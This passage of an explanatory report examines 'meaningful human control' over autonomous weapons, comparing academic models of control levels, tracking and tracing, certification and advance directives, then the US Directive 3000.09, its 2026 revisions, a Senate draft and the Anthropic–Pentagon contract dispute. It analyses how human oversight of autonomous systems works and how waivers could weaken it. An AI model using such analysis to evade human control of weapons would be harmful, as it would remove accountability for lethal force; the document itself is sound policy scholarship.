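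Another suggestion is to make the state pay for all harm to civilians, whoever was at fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that compensation does not replace punishment, and quote the Nuremberg tribunal's statement that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities".

The remaining job, "moral agency enactor", rests on the argument from dignity, which holds that a human being must make decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, because a machine is not a moral agent. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, argues that soldiers must acknowledge the personhood of their enemies even while killing them. He says that when a machine launches the attack, in a fundamental sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die. Burri objects that such a weapon is not disrespectful, just as a lion that hunts its prey is not inconsiderate.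 Amoroso and Tamburrini think this objection reduces killing to a check that the target is legitimate, when a soldier with a lawful target in her sights still has to decide whether to shoot.

### Strong control unless states agree otherwise

To turn the three jobs into a rule, Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, in which human control decreases from L1 to L5.

| Level | Who does what | When the model allows it |
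| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Always (default) |
| L2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Always (default) |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | By agreed exception, such as for targets chosen during planning, or in places without civilians |
| L4 | Software selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can veto | By agreed exception, only for defence against objects |
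| L5 | Software selects and attacks on the basis of goals set beforehand | Not at all, unless the area and time are so small that the choice of target is really the operator's |

Exceptions take the form of "bridge rules", which connect the ethical and legal principles to particular weapons. Each is an if-then rule that sets the level of control according to what the weapon does, where it does it and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in a sufficiently structured setting, a person must supervise it and be able to override it. Loitering, machine learning and swarming make a weapon less predictable, so they count in favour of L1 or L2.

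The difference between L1 and L5 can be small. A pilot might fire a salvo of missiles at a particular row of tanks and let the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. Amoroso and Tamburrini put this at L1, because the pilot has chosen the targets. The British Brimstone missile can also search a "kill box", an area that the operator marks out, and hit any matching targets it finds there. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider this a borderline case but would not make an exception for it. They point out that an early version of Brimstone could work only this way, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement for Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for laser guidance so that a person could pick the target.

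The model differs from the ICRC's two-tier approach mainly in its default. The ICRC's approach allows, within limits, whatever it does not ban. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's model, even a weapon that nobody has thought of yet must stay at L1 or L2 until states agree otherwise. That would close loopholes, but they want exceptions to require consensus, so a single state might block an exception that every navy considers essential. They hope the prospect of exceptions will reassure military powers, but it seems at least as likely that those powers would refuse to join until the text included the exceptions they wanted.

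The scale also measures who chooses targets, but not how well they choose. An officer who picks names from a software-generated list is at L2, and so within the default, even if he has only a few seconds for each name. To deal with this, the model requires designers to give operators understandable information about what the machine is processing and why it proposes a target, and requires armies to teach their personnel where the weapon is likely to fail. These requirements are much harder to check from outside than the presence of an approval button. Amoroso and Tamburrini call for transparency and verification, and want states to notify one another of proposed exceptions and justify them, but they do not name a body to do the checking.

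### A ship and a town

A warship's radar detects an incoming missile 20 kilometres away. If the missile flies at 300 metres a second, the crew has 67 seconds before it hits. At three times that speed, they have 22 seconds. The ship carries a Phalanx, an American radar-guided gun that can track and shoot at missiles by itself.

The gun is defensive, shoots at an object, works in open water and does not loiter, so it fits the exception for L4. An officer may let it fire automatically as long as someone can stop it. The three jobs are manageable here. The supervisor can hold fire if the radar track looks wrong, the officer who switched the gun to automatic can answer for that decision, and a missile has nobody aboard whose dignity is at stake. The exception covers only objects, so the ship would have to return to a higher level of control for a crewed aircraft. In practice, someone must be able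 to tell an aircraft from a missile within those 67 seconds.

Suppose an army sends a loitering munition over a town to look for mobile rocket launchers. One such munition, the Harpy NG, is a newer version of the Israeli radar-hunting drone and can fly over an area for up to nine hours. The army's munition is used to attack, looks for targets that nobody has identified yet, may kill the launcher's crew, flies over civilians and loiters. Each of these is a reason for strong control, so the model would require the munition to send back pictures so that an operator could choose the launcher, and would forbid its use without a radio link.

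This would have prevented the strike on the radar truck beside the clinic if the operator had looked at the clinic. But the enemy could easily make the munition useless by jamming the link. An army could try to rely on the narrow exception at L5, for example by sending the weapon to search one railway yard for three minutes. Amoroso and Tamburrini give no figures for how small the area or how short the time would have to be, so a treaty would have to supply them.

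### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) put less weight on when a person acts. They start from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, under which people are responsible for an act if the process that led to it could respond to good reasons and was their own. The process cannot respond to good reasons if a phobia keeps a man indoors while someone in the street needs help, and it is not his own if he has been brainwashed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon as part of the process by which people act, and turn the two requirements into conditions for machines.

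The first condition is tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For the facts, they borrow a definition from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A weapon tracks the presence of children at a target if two statements are true:

- If children were there, the weapon would register them.
- If no children were there, the weapon would not register any.

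Both must hold across a good range of circumstances, including ones that have not occurred, so a good test score is not enough. In one experiment, a program learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, and did it well, but it relied on the snow behind the wolves and would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This person need not be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink before driving.

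A weapon can meet the tracking condition and fail the tracing condition. Suppose an army has a munition that attacks rocket launchers, turns away whenever civilians are close, and does both reliably in the dry weather of the current campaign. It tracks what its commanders care about. The programmers know it would fail in snow, but they assume the commanders are responsible for where it flies. The commanders accept that responsibility, but after a day's training they believe the munition works in any weather. Even if every strike so far has been lawful, tracing fails because no one both understands the weapon and expects to answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this split between programmers and commanders as a responsibility gap.

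They also accept the uncomfortable result that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law, in order to win an advantage, satisfies both conditions. The weapon does what she wants, and she is clearly to blame. Meaningful control, in their sense, means that an attack can be attributed to someone, but not that it is lawful.

Today the two accounts mostly agree about the munition over the town. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that the robots of 2018 could not track the reasons the law requires, at least in unstructured surroundings. But they leave open the possibility that a highly autonomous weapon could one day be under meaningful control without anyone approving its attacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule that out except within very tight limits. Tracking is probably the better test of whether a weapon works, but it is harder to write into a treaty, because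 states would have to agree on how reliable a weapon must be and whose moral reasons it should follow. It is also much harder for an inspector to check than whether a weapon has a veto button.

### Heller's case against idealised soldiers

Kevin Jon Heller denies the assumption, shared by all these accounts, that adding a person makes an attack better. Heller is a professor of international law in Copenhagen who has advised the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on war crimes. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that critics compare machines with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and does what he intends, and that no such soldier exists.

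Human Rights Watch has imagined a soldier who meets a frightened mother and her children, who are playing with toy guns. It argued that a human would understand the fear and the game, and hold fire. In Heller's version, the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a friend killed, and the boys are fifteen, so the soldier may well shoot. In one experiment, researchers briefly showed American military cadets pictures of men holding either guns or harmless objects such as drills. The cadets mistook tools for guns more often after seeing the face of a Middle Eastern man in traditional clothing. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan.

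His most relevant evidence for the ship comes from a 1993 study of trained naval air-defence officers. In six 18-minute simulations, they used radar emissions, flight schedules, radio replies and changes in height and speed to judge how threatening approaching aircraft were. They gave more weight to information that supported their conclusions and ignored how reliable their sources were. Experienced officers were as biased as trainees.

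Supervising a machine adds further problems. People tend to trust automated systems too much, even when they are experts or have been warned. They can also trust them too little. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after ignoring data from the ship's combat system showing that the aircraft was climbing. People are also bad at watching a screen for hours and then making a hard decision in seconds. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, told the CCW in 2014 that meaningful control requires full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a quick way to abort. Heller thinks real operators will rarely meet these conditions, and that nobody could meet them for a swarm.

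He would replace control with "meaningful human certification", a term he takes from the engineer M. L. Cummings. Working without fear, noise or time pressure, people would choose a lawful target or class of targets and establish beforehand that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers.

Heller also rejects the argument from dignity. Christof Heyns wrote that a machine, "bloodless and without morality or mortality", cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to use force. Heller answers that the machine carries out rules that people gave it, so a person has made the decision to kill. People have also long used weapons without knowing the exact target. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, goes after any submarine within its range, and a bomber crew at 25,000 feet never sees the people it kills. Heller argues that if this kind of killing violates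 dignity, much of modern warfare does too.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks autonomous weapons are uniquely degrading, but it works less well against someone who would also condemn some older practices. For example, Heller compares autonomous weapons with "signature strikes", drone attacks on unidentified men whose behaviour fits a pattern, but whether those strikes respect their targets is also disputed. A harder problem for defenders of dignity is that autonomous weapons might kill fewer noncombatants than human troops would. Sparrow himself concedes that, if so, there is a strong case for using them.

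Heller answers stories of compassion like Orwell's with one from Anzio in the Second World War, where British soldiers spotted a German enjoying the spring weather and scared him away instead of shooting. Their sergeant was annoyed, because the man could now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Sparing one soldier may therefore lead to other deaths later. Heller adds that compassion cannot prevent accidental killings, and that soldiers also murder civilians on purpose.

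Heller points out that a responsibility gap already exists. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank has not committed a war crime, however careless the mistake. The important question is whether autonomous weapons would make such errors more often. He thinks the number of people involved may even help the prosecutor. If a weapon confuses police uniforms with military ones, the officer who activated it may be innocent, but a programmer who knew about the flaw could be guilty of aiding a war crime.

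That example is weaker than it looks, because aiding normally requires a crime by somebody else, and on these facts the officer has committed none. The comparison with soldiers also leaves out scale, since a software flaw is in every copy until someone finds it, while an honest mistake is usually limited to the soldier who makes it. If each programmer and commander knows only part of what matters, as in the example of the munition in snow, an army can create a gap that better training would have closed.

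Heller's evidence about human error is strong, but it does not show that any particular weapon makes fewer errors. He cites a Chinese system that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, about as well as people do. Military targets, unlike consumer goods, may be camouflaged, and an error rate of one in twenty would be alarming in a weapon. Heller acknowledges that some situations will remain difficult for machines, and he is predicting what they will eventually do.

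A more basic problem with his case for certification is that calm decisions made in advance are better only if the facts stay the same. The commander who released the radar-hunting drone was neither tired nor frightened, and her decision was sound until headquarters cancelled the raid and the truck moved. Certification would have helped if it had set limits like the ICRC's.

Amoroso and Tamburrini agree with Heller that supervisors trust machines too much, and for that reason refuse to make L4 the general rule. They would slow the weapon down until a person can make a real choice, while Heller would remove the person from the decision. For the ship, Heller's evidence suggests that the veto at L4 protects less than it seems to, and that most of the protection has to come from testing the gun and setting its limits. For the town, where an operator may have minutes to study a picture, the case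 for having a person decide is much stronger.

### Twelve experts and 156 distinctions

A treaty that required meaningful human control would need people from different professions to mean roughly the same thing by it. *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince, 2025) tested this with the repertory grid, a method from psychology that brings out people's own distinctions instead of making them choose from a researcher's list. The interviewer shows a person three items and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. The answer gives a "construct", a scale with two ends, such as "continuous control" and "set and forget". The person then rates all the items on that scale from 1 to 5.

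Between March and May 2024 the researchers interviewed twelve experts from Australia and the Netherlands for two hours each. Four worked in human factors, four in engineering and AI, three in philosophy and one in the military. They compared eight systems:

- a car
- a remotely piloted Reaper drone
- an anti-radar loitering munition
- a small drone that finds and kills a person by face recognition
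- a robot that takes instructions through a language model
- a robotic teammate
- a computer virus modelled on Stuxnet, which attacked uranium centrifuges
- a program that spreads propaganda on social media

The experts produced 156 constructs. The researchers grouped 111 of them by hand into 17 common constructs, of which autonomy, destructiveness and the timing of control came up most often. No construct was shared by all twelve experts. The researchers measured the overlap between each pair of experts by dividing the number of constructs both had used by the number that at least one had used. A score of 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical sets. The average over all pairs was 0.1755.

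That number is low, but it is hard to interpret because the researchers know of no other repertory-grid study that has used the measure. The method also encourages people to find their own words, and the experts were comparing systems rather than defining meaningful control. Twelve people, only one of them from the military, are too few to represent their professions. The study is better evidence that specialists lack a shared vocabulary than that they would disagree about a given weapon.

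For each common construct, van Diggelen and colleagues calculated how far the experts' scores for the same system spread around their average. The spread was small for the timing of control (0.7), whether someone can abort the action (0.6) and the predictability of the surroundings (0.7), though the last two figures each rest on only two mentions. It was about twice as large for trust, training and moral sensitivity (1.4 each). Experts seem to agree reasonably well about physical and procedural facts, which the bridge rules also use, but less about the human and moral qualities that are supposed to make control meaningful.

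The researchers also asked every expert how morally permissible each system was. On average, the experts rated the propaganda program least permissible and the face-recognising drone second least, but opinions varied widely. Some saw no fundamental difference between a drone that targets a face and a munition that targets a radar, though the argument from dignity depends on there being one. Several said they could not judge without knowing how the software had been tested and where it would operate.

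Parts of the concept look measurable. An inspector could record the level of control, the time between the last human decision and the strike, and whether the abort command works. But no one has yet shown how to combine these measurements into a score above which control counts as meaningful, and the disagreement over moral terms suggests that states would have to negotiate that threshold.

### Orders written in advance

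In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist S. Kate Devitt proposes giving up real-time control of some weapons and making the decision beforehand much more thorough. She is concerned with machines that people cannot follow as they act. Some are too fast, such as defences against cyberattacks. Some are too slow, such as an underwater drone that drifts for weeks while its operator loses concentration. Others, such as swarms, are too numerous. She argues that a commander can still be responsible for them, just as people feel responsible for a garden they planted six months ago.

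Her model is the advance care directive, a document in which patients set out which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. In an "advance control directive", a commander would set out beforehand how a weapon may be used. The commander would first rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced officers, slowing down fast systems and speeding up slow ones until people could follow each decision. The directive would then describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it may operate in, the missions it may carry out and the laws that apply. It would record the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and divide responsibility between the commander and the manufacturer. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and the records to keep for a later review.

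Consent to medical treatment is invalid if the doctor has misled the patient, and Devitt applies the same principle to command. A commander who received only part of the relevant information cannot take moral responsibility for what the weapon does. This is close to the tracing condition, but it also requires the commander's signature.

Devitt admits there is plenty of evidence that care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illness rarely follows the course that the patient and doctor imagined. She replies that a machine can be restricted to the situations its commander has planned for, and has no preferences that might change. That is a fair answer for the ship, where a directive could list the types of missile, the sectors of sky and the conditions for holding fire. It is much less convincing for the town, where whoever writes the directive would have to anticipate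 the clinic, the school bus and the cancelled raid. The analogy also hides the fact that a commander's directive, unlike a patient's, applies to people who have not agreed to it.

An advance control directive would permit weapons at L5, which Amoroso and Tamburrini almost entirely exclude. It would work well as an accountability attractor because it names the person who authorised the mission. It would work as a fail-safe only for problems the planners had foreseen. Devitt argues only that a justified weapon ought to have a directive, not that any particular weapon is justified, and she leaves the exact contents to each state. An outsider could therefore check at most whether an army had followed its own form. Even so, investigators would learn more from a dated document listing what the commander knew and allowed than from a log showing that someone pressed "approve".

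## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

The United States has had written rules for autonomous weapons since November 2012, before states began debating these weapons at the CCW. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is better known as Directive 3000.09. It requires the armed forces to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...".

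The directive sets out what developers must do and whose approval they need. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office led the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

### One munition, two reviews

Suppose the Army wants a munition that circles over a town, recognises mobile rocket launchers by their appearance and dives on them without an operator choosing which launcher to hit.

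Officials first have to classify it. The "specific target groups" that an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon include a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. "Any rocket launcher in the town" is a general class, so the munition is autonomous. It therefore needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding, unless the Army intends to use it only in one of these ways:

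- to defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by striking objects such as incoming missiles, while an operator supervises
- to defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way
- to apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, for example by jamming them

The exemption for ships with people aboard covers the Phalanx gun, which Amoroso and Tamburrini would also allow to fire automatically. No exemption covers the munition, which is an offensive weapon and may kill a launcher's crew.

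Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review either. The Army could avoid the review by removing the autonomous mode and having an operator pick each launcher, but a weapon with both modes would still need approval. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's rules on design, testing, training and legal review.

The Army can build and fly a prototype before submitting anything to the senior officials, because formal development typically begins only after an early design review, and "fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments. The munition then goes through two sets of checks.

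| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, doctrine and training allow it |
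| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | The legal review is complete |

The munition must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for input. This requirement resembles the limits the ICRC wants, but the directive sets no maximum time or area. A six-hour search of the whole town therefore meets the requirement as fully as three minutes over a railway yard, provided the commander intended it.

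Testers must try the munition against an enemy who adapts, so they would presumably use decoys, camouflage nets and jamming. They must also look for unanticipated behaviour and check that the software's safety features still work after any later change to it. The directive specifies no error rate and leaves officials to set thresholds for risk and reliability. It requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence", and minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. Whatever thresholds officials choose, testing can provide only limited proof of how software that has learned from examples will behave.

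Operators need an easily understood display that shows the munition's status and gives clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The Army must certify that it has trained them to exercise appropriate judgment. Its lawyers must check that the munition complies with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. This legal review is close in substance to an Article 36 weapons review.

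An approval covers only the weapon the officials reviewed. If engineers retrain the software to attack fuel trucks as well, and the change is substantial enough to fall outside the original approval, the Army must repeat both reviews. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver clause does not cover the separate duties to design for human judgment, test the weapon and have lawyers review it.

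Suppose the munition passes review, and on its first mission it dives on a launcher that has just parked beside a clinic. The commander chose the area and the time but never saw the launcher. Whether the commander exercised an appropriate level of judgment depends on what the reviewing officials had accepted.

### What "appropriate" leaves open

The directive's glossary defines "failure", "operator" and "target selection", but not "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive does not specify whether the commander or the operator must judge, whether they must do so before launch or before each strike, or what they must know about the target. Officials could therefore follow the directive by requiring an operator to look at every launcher, or by accepting the judgment of a commander who read that morning's intelligence and drew a box on a map.

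The central requirement also concerns what a design must allow, so a munition with a clear display and a working abort button can satisfy it even if the operator never looks at the screen. Other passages deal with conduct, requiring people who authorise or operate these weapons to do so with "appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war. The directive also incorporates the department's 2020 AI ethical principles, under which personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these passages specifies a level of judgment or care.

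The United States left the term flexible on purpose. In a 2018 working paper for the CCW's expert group, it argued that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation, and that judgment is different from control. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever the machine recommends controls the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. A pilot who fires a homing missile may have judged the target carefully but can no longer control the missile. The button example is a good objection to any rule that only requires a person to approve the strike. The preference for "judgment" also suits the United States because it already owns many weapons that nobody controls after launch.

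Some allies use similar language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes NATO's principle of "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and a British policy of "appropriate human oversight", although British doctrine also refers to meaningful human control. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the CCW's expert group.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. The stated aim of the directive's guidelines is narrower, which is to make failures that lead to unintended engagements less likely and less harmful. The directive does not address whether a machine should be allowed to decide to kill, which is the subject of the argument from dignity.

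Even critics who accept that the right level of judgment varies can ask who sets it. Under the directive, officials of the department that wants the weapon set the level for each case, and the text doesn't require them to publish or explain it. The phrase "meaningful human control" is hardly more precise, as the Dutch reading of it showed. But unlike the directive, Amoroso and Tamburrini specify which weapons need a person to choose each target.

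The directive's vagueness has sometimes hindered the weapons' developers. The national security site Lawfare reports that some leaders in the Department of Defense treated the original version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), as a de facto bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous systems. The 2023 revision tried to clear this up, and lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense. It added a flowchart and a working group that advises on the reviews, but no major new limits.

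### Did the January memo drop the requirement?

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set out a new AI strategy in a memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. He wanted an "AI-first" force and ordered seven projects to lead the effort. One, Swarm Forge, tests new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

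According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the memo "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. The memo's public text does not support this, since it mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor human judgment and repeals nothing. In June the president ordered an update to the directive, which would have been odd if Hegseth had already removed its main requirement. A Pentagon official also cited the directive that month as current policy. However, the memo has a classified annex that could address the subject.

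Human Rights Watch has a stronger argument that the memo's priorities conflict with the directive. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a statute, so the board could apparently waive the munition's testing as well as its senior review, which is more than the directive's own waiver clause allows. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

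Hegseth also told the department's chief digital and AI office to bring all AI policy guidance into line with the memo. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. If a weapon ran on such a model, testers would have at most a month to repeat the checks that the directive requires after a software change. The memo also demanded that AI contracts permit "any lawful use", which led to a dispute with Anthropic.

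In June, the official told the news site NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Having a person in the loop usually means that someone approves each attack, which the directive does not require for autonomous weapons. The official may have been counting the person who switches the weapon on. If so, the statement is true of the munition over the town, but it is also true of almost any other weapon.

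### The order to update the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon must then review it every year. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

The order does not use the phrase "human judgment". Its closest term is "controllability", defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. An operator could have that ability over the munition even if no one had assessed whether a particular strike was lawful. The order makes commanders accountable in a clause about censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, which does not mention attacks.

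Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, assessed the order for the Council on Foreign Relations with Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz found more continuity than change. He wrote that people had already expected an update and that it made sense given the pace of the technology, but that everything depended on its substance, which was still unknown. He was more worried about enforcement, because holding humans accountable works only if the people in charge respect institutional checks.

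Some analysts want the update to cover more than weapons in the ordinary sense. The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and officials tend to think of a weapon as the drone or missile that does the damage. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once can also select and engage targets, so the definition should include any software agent that can do this without further human intervention.

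The proposal closes a gap. If the Army's munition flies wherever a command program sends it and hits whatever the program designates, reviewers who looked only at the munition would miss the program that chooses the targets. However, a program that ranks targets for an officer to approve would still fall outside the core of the proposed definition, even if the officer approves every target.

The military's targeting doctrine does cover the planning that comes before an attack, and it also changed in 2026. Bloomberg reported on the revision in June, and the Russian state news agency Sputnik summarized it in Chinese in *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026). Under current rules, humans initiate actions. The revised doctrine envisages a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control, and suggests that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress may require fully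 autonomous systems. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff attributed the revision to several years of study.

On this account, the doctrine describes a possible future and does not authorise anyone to hand over decisions now. It still matters for the directive, because the level of judgment officers consider appropriate will probably depend on what their doctrine presents as normal.

As far as public reporting shows, the Pentagon had still not issued a new directive by early December 2026, despite the 3 September deadline. Unless it issued one without announcing it, the 2023 text was still in force.

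### What the Senate committee would put into law

Congress could set the basic rules itself instead of leaving them to the Pentagon. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added a section on autonomous weapons and military AI to its draft of the annual defence policy bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that most of the section came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the Republican majority accepted it. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was not trying to stop these weapons.

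The draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This is a stronger demand than the directive's, because it concerns what people do as well as what the weapon allows. The draft also requires that:

- human operators can supervise the weapon, and can intervene or end its operation
- a fail-safe lets people take manual control
- operators receive adequate monitoring data
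- the weapon keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets

Under a strict reading, these conditions would rule out the Army's munition whenever it lost its radio link. After the strike beside the clinic, investigators could use the records to see what the software had detected and why it selected that launcher. The draft would also write the existing review process into law, set up a repository for failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to NOTUS, the Pentagon would have to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

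The committee still did not define appropriate judgment. The draft leaves unclear whether an officer who had to approve forty targets in ten minutes would satisfy it, and the Pentagon would again be the first to decide. But the Barrier Removal Board could not waive these rules once they were law, because it can waive only non-statutory requirements.

Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by, for example, passing a law that makes humans central to decisions on the use of force. Nguyen wants Congress to write the revised directive into law once the Pentagon issues it. That would make the rules harder to loosen later, but it would also let the Pentagon write the text of the law.

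The House Armed Services Committee approved a less ambitious version on 5 June. It would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves more of the details to the department. Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would pass the full Congress.

### Changing the rule without changing its words

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has been in the directive since 2012, under three presidents, so a rule that a defence ministry sets for itself can evidently last. But it lasted partly because it was easy to comply with, and its effect depends on people and budgets that the Pentagon can change without amending the text.

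The directive requires reviewers to check that a weapon's AI is consistent with the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI. As of February 2026, the office that the Pentagon picked in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The directive also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to judge whether weapons work under realistic conditions. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the operational testing office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang.

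The demand for reviews may grow. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, describes as the military's 12th combatant command. It is meant to bring scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November calls for it to begin operating on 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but the memo says the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not come.

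The directive would apply to the new command, as it does to every part of the department. But Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", and the directive does not yet provide for that. Under the directive, the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies must design weapons for human judgment, test them, arrange legal reviews and submit the weapons for approval. Other combatant commands' duties mainly concern how they use weapons. If the new command develops its own weapons, an updated directive should give it the same duties as the services.

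Everyone who approves a weapon under the directive works for the Pentagon, and every member of the working group that advises them must be a federal employee or serve in the military. The defence acts for 2024 and 2025 require the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in Congress when it changes the directive, and to report to them on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Congress is a check from outside the department, but it is still part of the country that uses the weapons. Foreign governments and people living where the weapons are used have no access to the test results or the reasons for an approval.

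The Pentagon could update the directive so that the Army's munition needs neither senior review, while keeping the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment." It would only have to add another exemption to the list.

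## The contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The American AI company Anthropic supplied its large language model, Claude, to the Pentagon on terms that barred using the model for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to drop both bans. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security.

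### From contract to blacklist

The fullest public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August after Anthropic sued. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they always contained the two bans. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for top-secret work while the bans were in place.

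In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform through which the Pentagon offers AI models to its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In his AI strategy, he gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services and directed the Department of War to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

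Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work. He also warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the bans. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called these threats contradictory because they treated Anthropic as a danger but Claude as essential. He wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

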